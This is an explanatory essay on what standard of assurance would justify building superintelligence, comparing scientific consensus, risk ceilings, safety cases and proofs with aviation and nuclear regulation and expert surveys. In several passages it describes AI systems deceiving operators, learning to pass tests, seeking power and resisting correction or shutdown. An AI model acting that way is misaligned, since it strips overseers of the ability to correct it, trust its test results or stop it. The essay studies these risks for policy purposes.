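# What standard of assurance would justify building superintelligence

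## What a standard of assurance is and why superintelligence strains it

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, though several leading AI companies have said they intend to. Many scientists, campaigners and legislators say nobody should build one before showing, to some standard, that it will be safe, but they disagree about the standard. Some want a consensus among scientists. Others want a numerical limit on the chance of disaster, a structured argument open to review, or a mathematical proof.

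They are all asking for assurance, a term from engineering. It means confidence that a system is safe enough, justified by evidence that others can examine. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), the international vocabulary for the subject, bases the idea on claims about a system and the argument and evidence that support them. Assurance is different from safety. A bridge that nobody has inspected may be sound, and a developer may be rightly sure of its own system, but nobody else has grounds to rely on either. A standard of assurance is a rule that sets how much assurance a developer needs before going ahead, what kind it needs, and who judges whether it has enough.

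The people who propose such rules worry most about loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares official definitions, which vary. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes any loss of the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report limits the term to systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A brief loss of control that operators clearly could reverse would therefore meet the EU definition but not the report's.

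Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, has proposed three degrees of loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. A "deviation" does little damage and people can soon end it, "bounded" loss of control does severe damage that people can still interrupt, and "strict" loss of control is both severe and lasting. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) takes the broadest view, on which people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence and have long been able to. Proposals about superintelligence are mostly about the strict kind. A proposal that forbids "loss of control" without specifying which meaning it uses leaves the harm undefined.

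### The five parts of a standard

Any standard of assurance has to settle five things: what the harm is, how confident someone must be that it will not happen, what evidence counts, who judges that evidence, and which decision depends on the judgement. Regulators in the United States, for example, have settled all five for certifying new airliners.

In aviation, the harm is a "catastrophic" failure. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance to manufacturers, defines this as a failure that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. The required confidence is that such a failure be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen in the whole operating life of every airplane of the type. In numbers, its chance is about one in a billion per flight-hour. Designers must also assume that any single part will fail on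 any given flight, however unlikely that is, and make sure that the failure does not bring the airplane down.

The Code of Federal Regulations requires drawings, specifications, details of materials and manufacturing processes, calculations and test reports as evidence. The manufacturer also has to fly the airplane, for at least 300 hours if it has turbine engines of a type new to certified aircraft and for at least 150 hours otherwise. The FAA wants calculated probabilities to supplement engineering judgement and generally regards a calculation alone as insufficient.

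An airplane manufacturer has the burden of proof. It must show the FAA that its design complies, and the FAA then makes its own finding. The FAA can withhold approval without showing that the airplane is dangerous.

The decision is whether to award a type certificate, which approves the design and opens the way to producing copies and putting them into service. It does not govern whether the first airplane may be built. By the time the FAA decides, the manufacturer has built and flown at least one under a separate permission. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates* lists research and gathering evidence for certification among the purposes of that permission. The test crew must have a means of escape and parachutes. Aviation therefore has a legal way to test a machine that nobody has yet shown to be safe, with the risk falling mainly on a few people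 who agreed to take it.

### Four proposed standards

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on development until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Its standard of assurance is scientific consensus. Such a standard makes the scientific community the judge but leaves open what evidence should persuade it.

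A risk ceiling is a stated maximum for the estimated probability of a given harm, per year, per hour of use or per decision. The developer would have to estimate the chance that its system causes, say, human extinction, and show that the estimate falls below the ceiling. This approach follows the practice of nuclear and aviation regulators.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer writes it, and a reviewer looks for weak steps. The argument may or may not contain a numerical ceiling.

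Mathematical proof is the most demanding standard. The developer would write a formal specification, a mathematically exact statement of what the system must and must not do, and then prove that the system meets it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is a prominent advocate of this standard. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) concedes that "safe" is too general to define, so he would begin with a few clear red lines, such as forbidding a system to copy itself without permission or break into other computers.

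These four standards can be combined because each settles a different part of the problem. A ceiling sets the required level of confidence but not who should estimate the risk. Safety cases and proofs set the form of the evidence. One could require a consensus of scientists that a safety case, with proofs for some of its steps, shows the risk to be under a ceiling. The harder question is whether anyone could produce the evidence for any of these standards, given how developers make AI systems today.

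### Designed systems and trained systems

Engineers design an airliner, choosing each part for a reason they can state, and they know from long use how often many of the parts fail. Three hundred hours of flying are far too few to reliably reveal a fault that occurs once in a billion hours, so most of the assurance has to come from the design. Engineers can analyze it component by component and work out what would happen if each one failed.

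Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of a huge number of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, or weight, which is a number. Developers choose the general architecture, the data and the measure of success. A training algorithm then works through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. The trained model can write software or prove theorems, but no engineer decided what any one of its weights should be or what it is for.

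This leaves an assessor with no component failure rates to collect, because the FAA counts something as a failure when a part no longer functions as intended, and a model's weights do not crack or wear out. If a model deceives its operator, every part of it may be working exactly as training left it. The FAA would call that something closer to an error, meaning a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the agency addresses design errors through "development assurance" rather than by multiplying probabilities. The maker writes down the requirements, checks that they are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them. Developers can do some of this for the software around a neural network, but not for the inside of the network, because nobody wrote requirements for its parts.

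Developers also lack a full explanation of why their models act as they do, even though they can read every weight. Researchers can trace parts of a model's internal processing, but nobody has a complete account for a large model. Without one, it is hard to argue that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere.

A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer compares the evidence available in industry and in AI in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence under present conditions. Industrial risk assessors usually have years or decades of failure records and detailed causal models of the plant, while AI companies have benchmarks. The engineer is even more worried about hidden failures, which nobody notices until an emergency, like a flat spare tyre. Suppose a developer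 catches a model behaving deceptively in a test and trains it until it passes. The model may have become honest, or it may have become better at passing, in which case the training has hidden the fault from the developer.

People sometimes get assurance about things they don't understand. Regulators approve some medicines on the strength of clinical trials, without a settled account of how the drug works. But a trial exposes a limited number of volunteers to a limited harm, and a drug cannot detect that it is being tested. Neither condition might hold when testing a superintelligence.

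Russell thinks the companies brought the difficulty on themselves. In his parable, the early aviation industry gives up on engines and breeds ever larger birds until they can carry passengers. The FAA observes that the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, and asks the breeders for proof of safety. The breeders instead successfully lobby Congress to remove the regulations. Russell says AI companies object that they could not comply with any rule requiring a high-confidence statement about safety. They may be right about the systems they have chosen to build, but that is no argument against the rule. The parable is a good reply to the complaint that high standards are unfair. It does not show that a safer technology with the same abilities is available, and Russell admitted in the same talk that the alternatives were still some way from being able to replace products like ChatGPT.

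### What superintelligence adds

The difficulties described so far also apply to chatbots, but people can release a chatbot, see what goes wrong and fix it. Much of the assurance in other industries has come about this way. US rules require manufacturers of certain long-range airliners to report in-flight engine shutdowns and investigate those caused by the design. Data from each incident corrects earlier estimates.

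Strict loss of control would not allow the correction. Uuk and colleagues single out systems that seek power by gathering resources, preserving themselves and resisting interference, because this helps with almost any goal. They argue that recovering from a system that actively resists correction is a different kind of problem, not just a harder one, than recovering from a system that merely behaves unpredictably. People might then have no chance to learn from the first serious failure. A superintelligence with aims its makers did not intend would also be more like a saboteur than a faulty valve, and aviation offers no figures for that type of failure. The FAA's analysis excludes sabotage, and the agency does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on flight crew mistakes.

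There is also no obvious equivalent of the test pilot with a parachute. A realistic trial of whether a superintelligence would escape human control has to give it a real chance to escape, which puts everyone at risk. Uuk and colleagues run into a milder form of this problem with existing models. They graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and found that none gave strong grounds for expecting the same results in real-world use. They suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to get such evidence for the most dangerous properties. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so its verdict that loss of control is "weakly plausible" is already dated. That verdict is also a grade of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Their point about responsible research will not date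 as easily, because realistic tests become more dangerous as systems become more capable.

The strength of these arguments depends on how suddenly the danger arrives. If systems become more capable in small steps and people lose control gradually, each generation gives some warning about the next, and "irreversible" may be too strong a word for the early failures. But nobody can count on the change being gradual, and Uuk and colleagues caution that weak evidence of danger at present levels of ability does not limit how plausible the danger is at higher levels.

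### Permission to build and permission to operate

The standard should govern the decision whether to build a superintelligence, because harm could begin before release. A developer trains a model, tests it and often uses it inside the company before any customer sees it. A superintelligence capable of resisting correction could do so at any of these stages, so a rule that applied only at release could come too late.

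American law has dealt with a similar question. In 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fast breeder reactor, then a relatively new type, on Lake Erie about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission granted a provisional construction permit, although its own advisory committee on reactor safety had been noncommittal at best. Three unions challenged the permit, arguing that the commission had to be as sure of safety before construction as before operation. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the commission in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). At the construction stage, the commission needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor of that "general type" could run at the site without undue risk. The definitive finding, on the final design, could wait for the operating licence. The majority reasoned that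 reactor technology was changing fast and that engineers might solve some of the problems during construction. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance of construction permits*, a permit to build still carries no right to operate until the regulator has a complete final safety analysis and has made its own finding on the final design.

Justice Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Black. He wrote that once a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. The majority answered that the company was building at its own risk and that the commission had no authority to consider the investment. Douglas's worry seems reasonable for AI too, given the sums now going into it.

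Even the majority's position relied on the fact that a finished reactor does nothing until somebody loads the fuel and starts it. The public can let construction go ahead on a weaker finding because construction by itself releases no radiation. A neural network has no such inert stage, because training it means running it repeatedly, and in the later stages developers often have it use tools and carry out tasks. Permission to build a superintelligence is therefore largely permission to run it, so the stronger finding has to come before building begins.

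A regulator could still divide development into steps and require separate permission for a large training run, for continuing past a certain level of ability, and for the first use inside the company. The commission's reactor rules worked somewhat like this, letting the operator raise power only gradually, with a public hearing at each step. For AI, the approach would help if the danger grows smoothly with ability and if a model that behaves well at one step is not concealing what it would do at the next, a problem that does not arise with a reactor at a tenth of its power.

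Deciding early also means deciding with less evidence. The FAA judges a finished design and an airplane that has flown. Before a training run there is no finished design to judge, because the run produces it. Whoever decides would have the training method, the record of earlier and weaker models, and whatever theory connects them to a system that doesn't exist yet. That evidence would support roughly a finding about the "general type", which the Atomic Energy Commission considered enough to begin building a reactor but not to start it.

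## A scientific consensus that it can be built safely

The best-known proposal to have scientists judge whether superintelligence can be built safely is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in force until two conditions were met. One is strong support from the public, which the statement calls "buy-in". The other is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The rest of the statement is a short preamble.

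The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that organised an earlier open letter on extinction risk, reported more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch. The total later reached at least 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited scientists alive, along with five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The list shows that the demand appeals to people who agree on little else, but it is poor evidence of what scientists in general think, because anyone could sign and nobody counted the scientists who chose not to.

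The institute released a US opinion poll with the statement. Hardin (2026), writing for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The poll also found that 73% supported robust regulation and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The Center for AI Safety says the same poll shows that about two in three want to wait at least until superintelligence is "proven" safe. Agreement and proof are different standards, and we probably can't tell from the poll which one people had in mind. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the 5% figure to claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes too far, since a person can reject unregulated development and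 still want the country to move fast.

### What the scientists would have to agree on

The statement does not specify who counts as a scientist. Tens of thousands of people publish research on machine learning, but few of them study whether humans could control a superintelligence. Specialists in AI safety know the arguments about control better, but many entered the field because they were already worried. Security engineers, mathematicians and social scientists also have relevant knowledge. Whoever chooses the voters will largely determine the result, because these groups give very different estimates of the danger.

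"Broad" is also unclear. It could mean a bare majority, nine in ten, or near-unanimity, and it could require agreement across countries as well as within them. A consensus of American scientists might do little to persuade the Chinese government. It is also unclear how confident each scientist must be. If 95 out of 100 scientists agreed that the chance of losing control was about one in twenty, they would agree about the risk, but this would hardly be a consensus that superintelligence will be safe. In a yes-or-no poll, a scientist who was 60% confident of safety might vote the same way as one who was 99.9% confident.

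The most demanding word in the condition is "will". Scientists could agree that superintelligence *can* be built safely if they believed that a safe method exists. To agree that it *will* be, they also have to predict that the people building it will use that method, apply it correctly while competing with rivals, and stop thieves from copying the system and removing the safeguards. These are questions about companies and governments, on which a computer scientist has no special authority. Meeting the condition would also lift a general prohibition rather than approve one project, so unless some other rule limited who could build, scientists would have to vouch for even the most careless developer.

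"Safely and controllably" sets two requirements, and a system could meet one without the other. People could keep perfect control of a superintelligence and use it to oppress others, or they could build a benevolent system that might be safe but that nobody could stop. The wording excludes both. Bengio, in a comment that Hardin quotes, sets a stricter standard that few technologies would meet. He asks for systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misuse or because the system has the wrong aims.

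The statement's preamble defines superintelligence as systems that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, whereas Hardin's announcement uses "most". Today's models already outperform nearly everyone at many tasks, so the "most" wording could bring the prohibition into force much sooner.

The statement doesn't specify how to measure public buy-in or which countries' publics would have to agree. American opinion is at least wary. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Neither result shows how people would vote if scientists declared superintelligence safe.

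### Surveys, panels and the Asilomar conference

Someone would also have to find out whether a consensus exists. The easiest way is to survey a large number of researchers. A survey can reach people whom no committee would invite, and anonymity lets them disagree with their employers. But respondents usually answer in minutes, without seeing new evidence or hearing the best case against their view, and somebody still has to decide whether the distribution of opinions amounts to a consensus. In more structured exercises, experts break the risk into steps and estimate each one.

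Assessment panels work more slowly, since their members read the research, argue over a draft and publish a text they can all accept. The leading example for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and 33 governments back. It summarises the evidence for policymakers without recommending what they should do. The 2025 edition reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it only moderately likely but worth attention because the harm would be so severe. A panel can therefore report that no consensus exists and explain the reasons on each side, which a median does not show.

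In *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) looked for points on which people agreed. An eight-person committee wrote a draft from existing reviews and sent it to everyone attending a conference in Singapore in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, leading Chinese universities, governments and campaign groups. The committee revised the draft over several rounds of comments.

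The participants reached agreement partly by setting priorities for technical research and leaving policy out. People who disagree about whether to build superintelligence can still agree that somebody should study how to measure its risks. The document lists better methods for quantifying risk as an open research area, with a separate entry for assessing loss of control, and states that present science "does not fully cover all risks". Song and colleagues also call technical solutions necessary but not sufficient for overall safety. The scientists therefore agreed on what they still need to find out. The exercise does show that Chinese and American researchers, including employees of rival companies, can settle on a common text, which any worldwide consensus would require.

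Neither surveys nor panels have ever lifted a prohibition on AI research. The usual precedent for scientists doing so comes from biology.

In the early 1970s biologists were learning to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists warned that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg shelved the experiment. In 1973 researchers at a meeting in New Hampshire voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg.

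In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The signatories had no power to enforce the request, but laboratories appear to have complied.

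About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, then met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They sorted experiments by how dangerous they guessed each would be and matched each class to a level of containment, without trying to settle whether gene splicing was safe. Some containment was physical, such as sealed laboratories. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, also pressed for biological containment, meaning bacteria so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. The organisers wrote up the conclusions overnight, and on the last morning a large majority of the participants voted for them, with a handful objecting. Most experiments could go ahead under these conditions, but the most dangerous stayed off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules for the research it funded. It relaxed them over the following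 years as tests and experience suggested that the danger was smaller than many had feared.

Asilomar is the best evidence that scientists can pause their own work, agree on conditions and resume, but it was a much easier case than superintelligence. The biologists could begin with the mildest experiments and learn from them, and a weakened bacterium does not look for ways to survive. They left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, so their agreement covered only what laboratories could do safely. They also kept the ban on experiments they did not know how to contain. A conference that followed the Asilomar method today might allow weaker AI systems under graded precautions and forbid superintelligence.

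The scientists of 1974 could also stop without anyone's permission, whereas staff at AI companies cannot. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI research, but they do not call for an immediate pause.

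### What experts think now

The most cited figure for expert opinion is already old. It comes from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance that AI progress would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

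Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the survey because many questions seemed to adopt the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. Roughly one in seven of the about 20,000 researchers invited responded, and people who share his objection may be missing. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it tried four versions of the question and got similar results, with a median of 5% for three and 10% for the other. That is a fair reply to the charge that one badly worded question produced the number, but it does not address the missing responses or the suspicion that asking about extinction at all makes it seem more likely.

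Open-ended survey questions can produce very different results. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports on a University College London survey that let researchers describe their worries in their own words. They named misinformation, job losses and surveillance instead. Intelligibberish is an anonymous website, so it is weak support for the exact percentage, but the general result is plausible and compatible with the earlier one. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still mention misinformation first, because misinformation is already happening.

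Newer numerical surveys have reached smaller and more worried groups. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" According to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The organisers acknowledge that people who work on these risks are likely to have already decided that the risks are serious. One critic complained of an echo chamber, since the organisers chose attendees partly for their outlook and gave them memos from prominent members of the same circle. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

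Respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence. So two people who expected the same future could give very different numbers.

An audience at Harvard University gave even higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the AI Impacts question and found a mean of 50.5% before the event. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, so their answers are no guide to what scientists think, but they do show how much the result depends on who is asked.

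None of these surveys asked researchers whether they agreed with the statement's own proposition. They asked for the overall chance of disaster, which is lower than the chance of disaster if somebody builds a superintelligence. For example, a respondent who gives 10% overall, sees a 50% chance that anyone builds one in the relevant period, and expects all the danger to come from building it would put the chance of disaster at 20% if one is built. The surveys therefore probably understate how far researchers are from agreeing that superintelligence will be safe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, though they could favour this and still expect a safe method to be found.

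Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn them, and a single survey of this size cannot settle which. Either way, a consensus among experts who don't know the main arguments would be weak evidence that superintelligence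 can be built safely.

In an October essay, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers 2026), Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, describes the debate as layers of arguments, replies and replies to the replies. He admits that until recently his own objections came from the bottom layer. In early 2025, for instance, he argued that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. Gowers now takes the risk seriously enough to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, but he does not consider himself an expert and is too uncertain to urge a particular view on anyone. His account of how he reached this position is more informative than the answer a survey might record from someone like him.

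Some insiders are much more definite. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making an AI system's aims match what people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected that people would "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment. These statements bear more directly on the standard than most survey answers do, because they concern the methods available now.

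Geoffrey Irving is more pessimistic still. He was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), from October, he gave "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He does not claim the number is precise, but it reflects his view that several basic disagreements about AI are unresolved. He expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course, and he wants a pause now.

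*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of AI risk from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, at below 0.01%, and from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.9%. These figures come from different occasions and may refer to different outcomes, but no choice of definition will reconcile them. On any reasonable reading of "broad", there is no broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be built safely, or that it would be fatal.

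### Whether agreement would be enough

Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely, they could be wrong. In 1954, American weapons scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute very little. Their agreement didn't protect them, since they all relied on that assumption. Many of the biologists who worried about gene splicing overestimated the danger, and regulators could correct that by loosening the rules. A mistaken consensus that superintelligence was safe might leave nobody able to correct it. AI researchers also have a poor record of anticipating progress in their own field. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that after a decade in AI she was still "surprised again and again" by the speed of progress.

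A defender of this standard can answer that every standard relies on fallible people, and that a large and varied group is less likely to make a gross error than one company judging its own product. The second point is right when the group's members reach their views independently, but often they do not. Gowers began reading about extinction risk partly because he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him. That was sensible, but if thousands of scientists moved towards each other's views only because others disagreed with them, the consensus would grow without any new evidence.

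Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. Many of the people who know most about advanced models work for the companies that build them, and their salaries and shares may depend on going ahead. Excluding them would remove the obvious bias, but also most of the knowledge of unreleased models. The record so far does not suggest that employees simply reassure the public. Hubinger and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did the opposite, though some observers dismissed Hubinger's warning as marketing before Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. But it is easier for an employee to endorse tools for a possible slowdown than to vote against the company's main project when it seeks permission. One remedy is to make company scientists give evidence and answer questions, and leave the judgement to people with no stake in the outcome. Asilomar did not do this, and many of the people voting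 there wanted to run the experiments.

A consensus does not itself produce evidence. The participants at Asilomar could draw on existing knowledge of how bacteria survive and spread, and on containment methods from work with dangerous germs. Scientists judging a superintelligence would need something similar to examine: test results, a safety case, a proof, or a well-supported estimate of the risk. A regulator could perhaps judge such evidence directly, and without it the scientists would be voting on intuition. Consensus therefore cannot replace the other standards, but it can add a check on them, because a developer may find it harder to get a flawed argument past a whole field that is free to attack it than past a single reviewer.

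The policy analyst Dean Ball and other critics also objected that the statement lacks detail on how a moratorium would work and that one would be hard to carry out, according to the Center for AI Safety. The writer Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of shared concern can come first and motivate the detailed work. That is reasonable for an open letter, but a standard of assurance needs the detail. Anyone who turned the statement into law, as supporters of a legal ban would like to, would have to specify who would judge, what question they would answer, and what share of the votes would be needed.

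Those details would also decide whether a few dissenters could block superintelligence forever. They could if the rule required unanimity, since Yampolskiy and others are close to certain of catastrophe and might not accept any evidence. The word "broad" suggests a lower threshold, and the Asilomar vote passed despite objections. At a threshold such as four in five, a few holdouts could not block it. The larger obstacle is a split like the one Field found, between large groups who disagree about what kind of thing a superintelligence would be. That split might narrow if more researchers learned the arguments, or if experiments showed which group was right. Irving expects the answers to come too late.

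If he is right, the outcome depends on the burden of proof. The present disagreement among scientists would permit superintelligence under a rule that let companies build until scientists agreed on the danger, but it forbids superintelligence under the statement. Stuart Russell, who signed, defends that choice by denying that the proposal is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He sees it as a requirement for adequate safety measures in a technology whose own developers think it might cause human extinction. On this view, a permanent deadlock would not be a fault in the rule, because nobody should build a technology that experts cannot agree is safe. The institute adds that controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education could go ahead in the meantime. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure diseases that such tools could not will still believe that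 each year of delay means more deaths, and the statement offers no way to weigh those deaths against the risk.

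## How nuclear and aviation regulators set a risk ceiling and show it is met

Nuclear and aviation regulators, who have had to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for a useful technology, provide the models for a risk ceiling on superintelligence. They rely on their risk figures less than outsiders tend to assume.

### The American nuclear goals

For about three decades, the US nuclear industry had no official number for acceptable risk. In 1954 Congress required "adequate protection" of the public without defining it. Engineers could not calculate the chance of a serious accident, so they imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and designed barriers to cope. In 1975 a government study applied probabilistic risk assessment to reactors, estimating the chance of an accident by combining the chances of the events that lead to it. Four years later,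 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and a presidential commission urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain how safe it thought a reactor should be. The NRC history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the seven years of argument that led to an answer in 1986.

The commission first stated its goals in words. People should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant, and the risk to society should be no worse than that of competing ways to generate electricity. It then adopted two numerical objectives:

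- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year at the time, so a limit of 0.1% of that risk allows about 5 prompt deaths per 10 million people a year. Cancer killed about 2 in 1,000, so the limit for cancer deaths is about 2 in a million a year. The commission chose 0.1% because it thought people near a plant would then have no special reason for concern. This is a judgement about how much risk neighbours should have to accept. The commission added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

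Both objectives limit the risk to an individual regardless of how many people are exposed, so a plant with a hundred neighbours faces the same limit as one with a hundred thousand. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards proposed giving extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people at once, but the commission did not adopt the idea. The objectives also leave out evacuated towns and contaminated farmland. Anyone adapting them into a ceiling on the risk of human extinction would have to decide how the ceiling should account for the number of deaths.

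Nobody can observe a risk of 5 in 10 million directly, so engineers work with the risk of serious damage to the reactor's core instead. A trial version of the policy in 1983 set a target of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The commission left this target out in 1986 and brought it back in 1990 as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". NRC staff paired it with a second benchmark, that the containment building should fail in no more than one in ten core damage accidents. A plant that just met both would have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of core damage with a failed containment.

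The commission had also suggested a limit of 1 in a million per reactor-year for a "large release" of radioactive material. Its staff spent years trying to define "large" and gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent.

A US operator gets a licence by complying with the commission's rules, which require cautious design and several layers of protection. The commission uses the core damage and large release goals mainly to judge whether those rules are strict enough and whether a proposed new rule would improve safety enough to be worth having. In 1990 it decided that risk calculations were still too uncertain for such numbers to serve as "licensing standards or requirements". Behrens and Özcan make a common mistake in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* when they write that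 operators must demonstrate that they meet these figures.

Regulators have since given risk calculations a larger role. In April 2026 the NRC opened an optional licensing route called Part 53. Applicants who choose it have to show an appropriate level of safety using risk measures that the NRC accepts, according to *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. They still generally cannot rely on a single piece of equipment or human action to deal with an accident, however high its calculated reliability.

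### The British limits and the duty between them

British regulators set two thresholds for the yearly chance that a nuclear plant kills a member of the public, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). A risk above 1 in 10,000 is "unacceptable", and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator has a legal duty to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

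The phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) comes from English workplace law. In 1949 the Court of Appeal considered the death of a miner in a roadway collapse and held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there. Over 40 years, the expected number of deaths is 0.4. A new filter would halve the risk, saving an expected 0.2 lives. If the operator values a life at £2 million, the filter is worth £400,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the filter at a price of £500,000, but ALARP would require the operator to fit it, because £500,000 is not grossly more than £400,000. The operator could refuse if the filter cost £50 million.

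The operator has to show the regulator why each further reduction in risk would cost too much. This requirement gives operators a reason to keep reducing risk once they are below the ceiling, which a ceiling alone does not.

The weakness is the word "reasonably". In July 2026, the NRC proposed removing a similar principle, "as low as reasonably achievable", from American rules on radiation doses while keeping the dose limits. In Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says that designers of new reactors are "trying to hit a moving target" because people disagree about what is reasonable. He expects less change at existing plants, which have had procedures in place for years. A duty of this kind is harder to apply to a new technology because there is no body of good practice to compare a design with.

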